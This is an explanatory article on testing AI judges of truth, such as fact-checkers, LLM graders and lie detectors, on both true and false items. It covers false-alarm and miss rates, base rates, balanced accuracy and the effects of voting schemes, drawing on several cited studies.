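# Testing AI Judges of Truth on Both True and False Statements

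## The two error rates of a judge and why a test on falsehoods shows only one

An AI judge is a language model or trained classifier that labels an item, such as a claim, a news article or another model's answer, as true or false. For something like a proof or a piece of code, the labels are valid and invalid. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, describes a growing literature in which researchers use language models to assess claims and news automatically. AI developers also rely on judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists grading factual accuracy, assessing code quality and detecting harmful content among the usual tasks. A judge's mistakes carry over into the figures for every model it grades, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that such figures inform decisions about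 which models to release.

A judge can err by rejecting a true statement or by accepting a false one. Each error has its own rate, and one rate can't be calculated from the other. A test containing only false statements measures only how often the judge accepts falsehoods, so a judge can score above 90% on it and still reject most true statements.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Before testing a judge, the testers must decide the correct label of each item without the judge's help. A true item is one whose correct label is "true", and a false item is one whose correct label is "false". The judge can label either kind of item "true" or "false", so there are four possible outcomes, and each has a rate.

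| | Judge answers "true" | Judge answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **True item** | Correct acceptance. Share of true items: *accuracy on true items* | False alarm. Share of true items: *false-alarm rate* |
| **False item** | Miss. Share of false items: *miss rate* | Correct rejection. Share of false items: *accuracy on false items* |

The two rates in a row add up to 100%, so one number from each row is enough to describe the judge. Each rate is a share of its own row, not of the whole test, so an overall agreement figure can hide a much higher error rate in one row than in the other.

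*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to legal questions, has a real table of this kind. Human raters and an AI judge graded the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They agreed that 61.2% of the answers were correct and 27.1% were incorrect, a total agreement of 88.3%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the humans had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that the humans had rejected. The humans therefore accepted 72.0% of all answers, and the judge accepted 61.2 of those 72.0 points, which gives it an accuracy of 85.0% on true items and a false-alarm rate of 15.0%. On the 28.0% that the humans rejected, its accuracy was 96.8% and its miss rate 3.2%. The judge was nearly five times as likely to err on a correct answer as on a wrong one, partly because it marked down answers that were accurate but short on detail. If the test had included only the wrong answers, the judge would have scored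 96.8% and the test would not have revealed how often it rejected correct ones.

### How other papers name the same errors

Most papers use the vocabulary of medical testing, where a result is "positive" or "negative". For a judge of truth, "positive" can refer to either true or false statements. A researcher looking for hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a model) will probably call a hallucination positive, while a researcher grading exam answers will probably call a correct answer positive. Every term built on "positive", such as "false positive", therefore switches meaning between the two.

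| Term in a paper | If "positive" means true or valid | If "positive" means false or violating |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, recall, true positive rate | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items |
| Specificity, true negative rate | Accuracy on false items | Accuracy on true items |
| False positive rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
| False negative rate | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |

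Papers currently use "false positive" for opposite errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) uses it for a factually correct answer that a labeller flagged as a hallucination. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026) uses it for a wrong answer that the judge passed as correct. "False negative" is also ambiguous. It means a missed violation in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judges on human-rights questions, and a rejected piece of correct code in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). Readers therefore need to find where a paper defines its positive class before reading its numbers.

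Terms for a judge's general leaning need the same care. "Strict" and "lie-biased" usually mean rejection bias, a tendency to answer "false" whatever the item. "Permissive", "lenient" and "truth-biased" usually mean acceptance bias, a tendency to answer "true" whatever the item. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), for example, calls a checker that rejected valid arguments "too strict" and one that accepted proofs with a missing step "too permissive". Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call acceptance bias "agreeableness". Many readers take "conservative" to mean quick to reject, but Collot and colleagues use it for a judge that seldom gives the positive label. If the positive label is "violation", such a judge accepts nearly everything.

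Some papers also report a judge's leaning as a number that can be mistaken for an error rate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting wrong answers. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of true items and 10% of false items, and the test has 100 true items and 900 false ones. The judge will make 10 false alarms and 90 misses, so its leniency will be 90% even though it leans neither way. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that 60 to 65% of the best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong solutions. Converting that share into a miss rate requires knowing how many right and wrong solutions were in the test.

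### What a score on falsehoods leaves open

A program that labels every statement false scores 100% on a test made only of falsehoods and zero on true statements. It cannot tell the two apart, yet on the falsehoods-only test it outscores any judge that labels even one item true.

Such judges exist in practice. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write small programs that each had to accept every valid solution to a task and reject the invalid ones. Some of the programs rejected everything. In one case, where the task was to file a credit-card application, the program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up. All nine valid solutions in the test used that look-up, so the program rejected them all. A program like this looks flawless if it is tested only on invalid solutions. Yin and colleagues guard against this by requiring that their test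 cases expose three trivial checkers, including one that always accepts and one that always rejects.

Simple arithmetic gives the exact size of the gap. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy on false items, which the test measures, and *t* its accuracy on true items, which it does not. Balanced accuracy, one common summary of a judge, is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (*a* + *t*) / 2

Since *t* can be anything from 0 to 1, balanced accuracy can be anywhere from *a*/2 to (1 + *a*)/2. That range is 50 percentage points wide however many falsehoods the test contains, because adding falsehoods makes the estimate of *a* more precise but gives no information about *t*.

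In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested GPT-5.2, without its reasoning mode, on 4,618 falsified definitions of technical terms. The model rejected 96.2% of them. From that score alone, its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 48.1%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 98.1%. They also tested the model on the genuine definitions, and it accepted 16.3% of them, so its balanced accuracy was about 56%.

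A bad result on a falsehoods-only test is real evidence against a judge at its current settings, while a good result is weak evidence in its favour. A judge that catches only 10% of falsehoods cannot have a balanced accuracy above 55%, however well it does on true statements. But a judge that catches every falsehood could still have a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance, if it also rejects every true statement.

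Plain accuracy in use can vary even more, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of false items in the material being judged. If one item in ten is false, a judge with 96.2% accuracy on false items could label anywhere from 9.6% to 99.6% of all items correctly, depending on its accuracy on true ones.

Testing only on falsehoods can also change which judge ranks higher. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors of invented content on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained a hallucination. A specially trained version of Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and flagged 0.3% of the clean ones. The trained detector scores 15 points higher on the 20 bad reviews alone, but Claude has the higher balanced accuracy, at about 92% to 89%. Twenty cases are too few to settle which is better, and someone who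 wants a first screen before human checking may well prefer the detector that caught every hallucination. They would still need to know that it also flagged about 250 clean reviews, which a test on falsehoods alone would not have shown.

### Why researchers build such tests anyway

Tests that use only falsehoods do so largely because people worry about falsehoods. A platform or regulator that fears propaganda wants to know how much of it gets through, and the miss rate measures that directly.

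Falsehoods are also easy to make. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, produced them with prompts of a sentence or two. ChatGPT mostly refused when they asked outright for misinformation, but never refused to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a false story they supplied. Ejaz and colleagues made theirs without a chatbot. Their program used standard language-processing tools to delete a phrase from each genuine definition or swap some of its words.

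True items are also harder to label than false ones. Planting one false claim is enough to make an item false, but labelling an item true requires checking every claim in it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) ran into this problem when it tested judges on answers that either repeated a planted falsehood or avoided it. The judges often flagged answers that had avoided it, which looked like false alarms. Human reviewers checked 25 of these cases and found no clear false alarm: 22 answers contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. Labelling every answer without the planted falsehood as true would therefore have counted correct flags as mistakes.

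### Chen and Shu's detectors

Chen and Shu tested whether misinformation from language models is harder to spot than misinformation from people. Their dataset leaves out factual news because they compare two kinds of falsehood, and their "success rate" is accuracy on false items. On false political stories from the Politifact dataset, GPT-4 with a plain prompt caught 48.6% of the human-written originals. It caught 41.7% of ChatGPT's paraphrases, 34.8% of its more persuasive rewrites and 22.0% of the stories ChatGPT expanded from the opening sentences.

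This design mostly works for the question Chen and Shu asked. They gave the same detector, with the same prompt, the same false content in different wording, and it missed more of the machine-written versions. But they told the model to make its rewrites "serious, calm and informative", and that style might make any story more believable, including true ones. Without true stories rewritten in the same way, we can't tell whether the detector became more likely to accept any story or worse at distinguishing true stories from false ones.

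Comparisons between detectors are less well supported. Chen and Shu conclude that GPT-4 can outperform humans at spotting machine-written misinformation, but a more suspicious judge would get the same advantage without being any better at telling true from false. Step-by-step reasoning raised ChatGPT-3.5's success on the original Politifact stories from 15.7% to 39.9%, but it too may have only made the model more suspicious. The ten human evaluators also saw only false items, so the one who scored highest in six of the eight categories may have been the most discerning or merely the most distrustful.

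The very low scores support firmer conclusions. GPT-4 caught 10% of the news stories that ChatGPT had invented from scratch, and ChatGPT-3.5 caught none. Even if they judged every true story correctly, their balanced accuracy on such material would be 55% and 50%.

### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks online falsehoods, tests chatbots rather than dedicated judges, but a chatbot that debunks a claim has in effect labelled it false. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* uses ten provably false claims and no true ones. Testers put each claim to the chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Analysts then score each chatbot's 30 replies as debunks, non-responses or misinformation.

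NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and described the task as "distinguishing facts from falsehoods". The audit tests only false claims, so it cannot measure that ability. It measures how often a chatbot repeats a current falsehood to someone who asks about it in one of these three ways, which is arguably the main thing for a watchdog concerned with the spread of hoaxes. The trend is harder to interpret because non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so by subtraction the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Each audit also uses claims circulating at the time, and some months' hoaxes may be harder than others.

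High scores on a test of only false claims call for the most caution, because a chatbot that disputed every claim would score 100%. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the answer engine Perplexity debunked 100% of the false claims in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

Some tests still use only false statements. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and put all 30 to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. Both findings concern only false narratives. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact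 shelled, and every chatbot challenged the premise. One more question, asking why Russia had shelled it, would have tested the same chatbots on a true premise.

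## Checking whether the judge rejects true statements

The direct way to find a rejection bias is to give the judge statements that are certainly true and count how many it calls false. Researchers have found large biases this way in AI judges of technical definitions, political headlines and spoken denials, even though each judge did well on false ones.

### Running the check

Testers should run the judge with the same prompt, settings and web search access that they plan to use, because changing any of these can change how often it rejects true statements. The true items should resemble the material it will be used on. A judge of news may need a separate check for each genre, which is why *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) measures false alarms on entertainment stories and hard news separately.

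A small sample is enough to expose a severe bias. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 5% will reject five or more of 20 true items only about three times in a thousand, so five rejections are strong evidence that the rate is higher. Accepting all 20 is much weaker evidence that the rate is low, because a judge that rejects one true item in ten still has a 12% chance of accepting them all.

If the judge can answer "unsure", testers should count those answers separately. A judge that answers "unsure" on a true statement has failed to confirm it but has not raised a false alarm.

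The next step is to read the judge's reasons for each rejection. Sometimes the judge is right and the item is flawed, as the human reviewers in *Eval-Pair Matrix* found in most of the cases they checked. If the judge is wrong, its reason may suggest a remedy. If the reason is that it has no record of an event, the judge probably needs web search or supporting documents. If it applied a stricter standard of precision than the testers do, the prompt needs to spell out their standard. A judge that cites nonexistent faults is harder to fix, and its explanations may mislead anyone who relies on them.

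These reasons are clues, but they may not be what caused the verdict. When a model gives its label before its explanation, the explanation may just be a justification of that label.

### Six judges of software definitions

Ejaz and colleagues ran this kind of check with 4,618 definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard vocabulary for software engineering that draws on 141 other standards. They used the original definitions as true items and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. They then asked six model configurations "Is this technical definition correct?" and told them to answer true or false and explain why.

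They expected the models to accept nearly all the genuine definitions, which had probably been in the training data, and to struggle with the falsified ones, but the results showed the opposite. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last two follow from their counts.

| Model | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Balanced accuracy | Share of all items labelled false |
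|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-5 Nano, no reasoning | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% | 90% |

Half of the definitions were false, but five of the six configurations labelled between 78% and 90% of all the definitions false. Opus 4.6 had the lowest score on the falsified definitions but the highest balanced accuracy. Anyone who had chosen a judge by its score on the falsified definitions would have picked GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which rejected five out of six genuine definitions and had the lowest balanced accuracy.

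GPT-5 Nano's counts on falsified definitions add up to 4,355, so 263 answers are missing. Even if all of them had been misses, the model's balanced accuracy would be about 59% and its place in the table would not change.

Turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode doubled its accuracy on true items, from 16.3% to 33.2%, and left its accuracy on false items almost unchanged. A test on falsified definitions alone would have shown almost no effect from reasoning.

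Ejaz and colleagues also read a sample of the explanations, including 50 wrongful rejections from each configuration. They classed some of the reasons for rejection as sound criticisms that applied too strict a standard. They classed the others as wrong, because the model had misread the definition, cited a fault that wasn't there or judged the definition against a different concept. In five of the six configurations, between 86% and 98% of the sampled rejections rested on wrong reasons.

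GPT-5.2 with reasoning was the exception. In 62% of its sampled rejections, it made an accurate criticism but held the definition to a stricter standard than correctness requires. If the same share holds for all its rejections, accepting those definitions would have raised its accuracy on true items to about 75%, level with Opus 4.6. But a looser standard would probably also have led it to accept more falsified definitions, especially those that lacked only a qualifying phrase. Opus 4.6, for example, identified the flaw or engaged with it in 62% of its sampled misses and accepted the definition anyway.

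The explanations also suggest that these judges do more than answer "false" by habit. When GPT-5.2 without reasoning correctly rejected a falsified definition, its explanation was accurate in 88% of the sampled cases. The model seems able to find real faults, although it also reports faults that don't exist. The 88% figure may be somewhat high, because the human readers knew what the program had changed and could have accepted a vague complaint about missing detail as a correct diagnosis.

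### Whether the rejections were mistakes

A model might reject a genuine ISO definition because it had learned another correct one. Other glossaries define the same terms with different wording, detail or emphasis, and some ISO entries contain several definitions. However, Ejaz and colleagues found no sign that the models preferred definitions from other standards, and most of the model explanations they read contained plain errors.

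Even if other good definitions exist, they would not justify the rejections, because the models had to say whether a definition was correct, and two different definitions can both be correct. The objection is stronger for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. "Correct" can also mean "complete and precise", so much of that configuration's apparent rejection bias may be a disagreement about the standard. A prompt that stated the standard would help settle this, but Ejaz and colleagues used only one prompt.

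A more serious problem is that the models may not have been given the term each definition was meant to define. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but none for the term. One of their genuine definitions describes a variable that determines a neural network's structure and how it learns. This defines a hyperparameter reasonably well but a neural network's weights poorly. A model given only the definition has to guess the term before it can judge whether the definition fits.

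If the models weren't shown the term, that would easily explain some of their errors. A model that guessed the wrong term would seem to have a different concept in mind, which Ejaz and colleagues counted as a wrong reason. They describe one GPT-5.2 answer as mentioning a "standby element", and the term was "standby redundancy". The model may have seen the term, but it could also have worked it out from the definition, which describes spare parts left idle until something fails.

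The study is still good evidence that these models, with this prompt, rejected most of the true items they received. It is weaker evidence for Ejaz and colleagues' conclusion that the models misunderstand software terminology. Rerunning even a hundred of the genuine definitions with the term included would show how much of the rejection came from the prompt.

### ChatGPT 3.5 and true headlines

An earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), measured how such a judge's verdicts affect the people who read them. ChatGPT 3.5 checked 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. Half of the 40 favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans.

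| | ChatGPT answered "true" | Unsure | ChatGPT answered "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines as false but only 15% of the true ones as true. If "unsure" counts as wrong, its accuracy on the whole set was about 52%, the figure that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives in a reanalysis of the data.

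ChatGPT failed differently from the definition judges. It called only 20% of the true headlines false, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 84% of the genuine definitions. Most of the time, ChatGPT could not confirm a true headline, often because it had no information on whether the event had happened. DeVerna and colleagues also tried prompts that forced it to choose between true and false, but its overall accuracy did not improve.

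They then showed the headlines to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact checks, some saw fact checks by humans, some always saw ChatGPT's fact checks, and some could choose whether to see them. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

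Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, nearly all because people believed true headlines 15.6 points more often. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. Among people who always saw ChatGPT's checks, discernment was 4.5 points lower than without any checks, though this difference could be due to chance. The comparison suggests that much of a fact check's value can come from confirming what is true, which ChatGPT seldom did.

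ChatGPT's mistakes also did harm. When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about 9 points. ChatGPT had some good effects too, such as making people 11 points more willing to share true headlines that it had confirmed.

These last results come from an exploratory analysis of very few headlines, four true ones that ChatGPT called false and two false ones it was unsure about. People without fact checks saw the same headlines, so the fall in belief did not happen just because the four true ones were hard to believe. But the size of the effect could be quite different for four other true headlines.

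### Newer tests of AI fact-checkers

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a newer model with web search did much better on true headlines. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 participants to rate their trust in recent political headlines, question a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 about them, and then rate them again. One version of the chatbot searched left-leaning news outlets and the other searched right-leaning ones. Both had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

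Across the two versions and two experiments, the chatbots correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines and between 85% and 91% of false ones, so they showed little of the imbalance that DeVerna and colleagues found. But when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it.

This experiment is related but not an exact replication. It measured trust instead of belief, and participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions. All the false headlines also came from the kind of fact-checking sites the chatbots were supposed to consult, which gave them an advantage many judges lack.

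Access to evidence probably explains much of the improvement. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without outside evidence, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Reasoning modes added little, while web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50.

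With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90. This is weak evidence of the model's judgment, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and a model that found the right summary could copy the answer. Macro F1 also combines errors in both directions, so a low score doesn't show whether a model rejected too many true statements or accepted too many false ones.

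### Honest speakers and an AI lie detector

Some researchers ask AI models to judge whether a speaker is lying. Unlike a fact-checker, the judge usually has no outside evidence and must rely on what the person says and how they say it. Researchers can run the same check here, using honest statements as the true items and lies as the false ones.

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and collected more than 19,000 judgments. They varied the length of the recordings, whether the model received video or only sound, the share of liars, and the character the model played, such as an FBI analyst or a student.

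Some of the recordings showed people denying that they had cheated in a game. In short interrogations of this kind, the model caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of honest denials, judging the rest to be lies, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a university report on the research (Higley, 2025). Its balanced accuracy was about 53%, barely above chance, despite its high score on lies.

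The bias went the other way when people talked about their friends. The model judged 71.7% of those statements to be honest, and its overall accuracy was 57.7%. If half of the statements were honest, as is common in such experiments, it accepted about 79% of the honest statements and caught about 36% of the lies. A model that shows a rejection bias in one setting may therefore not show it in another.

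In a larger follow-up, how often the models accepted true statements depended heavily on the material. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave written statements to four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told them to apply one of seven theories of deception. One theory holds that liars give themselves away through emotions they cannot hide. When the prompt included that theory's core principles, the four models together accepted 96% of genuine hotel reviews and caught 30% of fake ones. On interviews in which students denied cheating, the same models with the same theory accepted only 25% of honest denials and caught 76% of lies.

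The choice of theory had a similar effect. The models accepted 39% of honest statements and caught 78% of lies when using the theory that honest people offer details others could check. They accepted 89% of honest statements and caught 13% of lies when using the theory that people are honest by default. Even a modest change to a judge's instructions can therefore reverse its bias, so testers should repeat the check on true items after every such change.

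### How overall accuracy depends on the share of lies

Overall accuracy depends on the share of false items, *p*, as well as on the judge's accuracy on true items, *t*, and on false items, *a*:

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *t* + *p* × *a*

For the short interrogations, *t* is 19.5% and *a* is 85.8%. If one statement in ten is a lie, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 19.5% + 0.1 × 85.8%, or about 26%. If nine in ten are lies, it is about 79%. Accuracy is higher only because more of the statements are lies, which the judge labels correctly more often than true statements.

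In 1999, the communication researchers Levine, Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack documented what they called the veracity effect in people. People usually believe what they hear, so they are better at recognising truths than lies. Park and Levine then developed a probability model based on the formula above. Levine explains that it predicts people's overall accuracy will rise in a straight line as the share of honest messages grows. For a judge with a rejection bias, accuracy instead rises with the share of lies.

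The table shows the formula's results for the lie detector and two of the definition judges. The last column shows the score of a judge that calls everything false.

| Share of false items | Gemini 1.5 Flash, short interrogations | GPT-5.2, no reasoning, definitions | Claude Opus 4.6, definitions | Always answers "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 24% | 73% | 10% |
| 25% | 36% | 36% | 72% | 25% |
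| 50% | 53% | 56% | 69% | 50% |
| 75% | 69% | 76% | 66% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 88% | 64% | 90% |

When nine items in ten are false, the lie detector's overall accuracy is 79%, lower than the 90% it would score by calling every statement a lie. The share of false items also affects which definition judge has the higher overall accuracy. Opus 4.6 scores higher until about 64% of the definitions are false, after which GPT-5.2 without reasoning overtakes it. If a test contains only false statements, *p* is 100% and accuracy on true items drops out of the formula.

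The effect can be severe because most people are honest most of the time. Markowitz and Levine's 2025 study also used longer interviews, on which human judges had been right more than 70% of the time. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports that the model's overall accuracy on these interviews was 42.7%. Markowitz and Levine found that it fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistically low. When nearly everyone is honest, overall accuracy is close to accuracy on honest people, so the model must have called most of them liars.

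The formula assumes that *t* and *a* stay the same as the mix changes. This assumption held reasonably well for people. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues found the predicted straight-line relationship in all three of their experiments, which had 120, 205 and 243 participants. The assumption should also hold for an AI judge that sees one item at a time and has no information about the mix, provided that the items stay similar. If many new falsehoods appear and they are harder to spot than the ones in the test, *a* will fall as *p* rises, and the formula will overstate the judge's accuracy unless the testers measure *a* again.

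## Checking whether the judge accepts false statements

Some judges accept nearly every statement as true. A test made mostly of true statements hides this acceptance bias, because the judge will still be right about most of them. To find the bias, testers need to give the judge statements that are certainly false and count how many it calls true.

Testers usually have to collect false statements deliberately. If 7.5% of a model's answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain only about seven or eight wrong answers. That is too few to tell a judge that catches half of them from one that catches a quarter.

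The judge's explanations can also show whether it noticed the flaw in an item it accepted. Stricter instructions might help if it did, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did with the software definitions, but they would help less if it missed the flaw.

### Fourteen judges of feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues found a strong acceptance bias when they tested judges of programming feedback. They asked 14 language models to correct 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments and comment on the mistakes. Each model then judged the comments from all 14, including its own. The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the corrected program, and had to analyse each comment before labelling it valid or invalid.

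Human experts labelled every comment from six of the models. They marked a comment invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. They found 453 invalid comments, about 7.5% of the total.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

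Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it will correctly accept 888 and correctly reject about 19, for an overall accuracy of 90.7%. A program that accepted every comment would score 92.5%. The judge scores lower because it wrongly rejects 37 valid comments and catches only about 19 invalid ones. It would score higher than the program only if more than about 14% of the comments were invalid.

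The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 14 judges, it caught the most invalid comments and accepted the fewest valid ones. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Judge | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy with 7.5% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 96% | 25% | 60.5% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 68.7% | 81.5% |
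| Always answers "valid" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 92.5% |

Overall accuracy ranks the three in the opposite order from balanced accuracy, so anyone choosing a judge by overall accuracy on this material would pick the program that reads nothing.

A judge with an acceptance bias also makes good and bad models look more alike. The example judge would accept about 94% of the comments from a model whose comments are 92.5% valid, and about 90% from a model whose comments are 70% valid, so a real difference of 22.5 points would shrink to less than five in the judge's acceptance rates.

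A model's Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers, is a poor guide to how well it judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the research group's summary of its own project, reports that models with high ratings were not reliably better at catching invalid comments.

The study covers only one task. Its newest judges were GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, so current models may do better. The prompt may also have encouraged the judges to accept comments. It presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work, and its worked example includes a comment labelled valid, the only one from the example that Jain and colleagues print.

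### Majority voting and the minority veto

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. Jain and colleagues tried accepting a comment only if at least eight of the 14 judges labelled it valid. They used the votes to estimate the share of each model's comments that was valid, then compared the estimates with the experts' figures for the six labelled models. The largest error was 14.8 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the worst single judge's 17.6.

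Much of that error came from missing votes, which count against the comment under this rule. The judges gave no usable label in 9.7% of cases, often because they had not followed the required format. After the researchers repaired most of the missing votes, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. Majority voting still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, since it cannot reject a comment that most judges accept.

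*SLMJury* found even less benefit from voting. Its best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Debate lowered accuracy from 87.8% for one copy of Qwen3-4B to 87.0% for three copies that read and criticised each other's verdicts. When the copies disagreed at first, a correct copy changed its verdict in response to the wrong ones in 35 to 40% of cases.

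Jain and colleagues got better results with a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid. After the repairs, its largest error was 2.8 points. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones. Missing votes mattered less because they did not count as votes to reject.

The veto is therefore better at estimating a model's overall quality than at catching invalid comments, 69% of which it still accepts. Its estimates are close partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With 7.5% of comments invalid, the veto wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all comments and wrongly rejects about 4.2%, so it overestimates the valid share by only one percentage point. If half the comments were invalid, the same error rates would make the estimate 32 points too high.

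Jain and colleagues used the human labels to help choose the four-vote threshold, so a different task or set of judges would need its own. Lowering the threshold catches more invalid comments but also rejects more valid ones. Even a threshold of one vote would have missed the invalid comments that all 14 judges accepted. It could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, because only about 58% were recognised as valid by all 14 judges.

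### Correcting the estimates with human labels

Jain and colleagues also tried estimating each judge's error rates and correcting for them. Let *g* be the share of a model's comments that are valid, and let *t* and *a* again be a judge's accuracy on true and false items. The judge should then accept this share of the model's comments:

share accepted = *g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *a*)

The first part is the valid comments that the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid comments that it accepts. The usual correction for a single judge is based on the same equation.

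Testing 14 judges on 14 models gives 196 observed shares. These depend on 42 unknown values, one *g* for each model and a *t* and an *a* for each judge. A regression program estimates the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

The program cannot do this reliably from the verdicts alone, because a high acceptance rate can result from either good comments or lenient judges. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore gave it the experts' labels for some of the models and penalised solutions that disagreed with those labels, most heavily for getting a judge's accuracy on false items wrong. With labels for one model, the program was about as accurate as the veto, and with labels for five, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

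That result is less impressive than it looks, because the share of comments the experts found valid only ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across the six models. Guessing each model's share from the average of the other five, without using any judges, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a much worse model, where a correction would matter most.

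The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the comments, but the veto results suggest that they differ between models. If the veto's error rates had been the same for every model, it would have overestimated the valid share of GPT-4's comments by about five points, but its largest error for any model was 2.8 points.

The regression requires every judge to assess every model's comments, and people to label all the comments from at least one model. Labelling the comments from five of the six models took Jain and colleagues about 200 hours. The regression gives a better estimate of how many comments are invalid, but it doesn't identify which ones. A teacher who wants to keep invalid comments away from students would still need a better judge or a human check.

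### Judges that lean in opposite directions

Acceptance bias is common but not universal. The three best judges in *SLMJury* probably had it, even though they could see the correct answers. Accepting wrong solutions made up 60 to 65% of their errors, which would happen with unbiased judges only if most of the solutions were wrong. That seems unlikely, because the two models that wrote the solutions were right on 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions.

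Other judges err in different directions on the same task. For *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) needed a judge to compare answers to GSM8K questions with an answer key. They manually checked 100 gradings from each of three models.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15 | 0 |
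| GPT-4o | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 0 |

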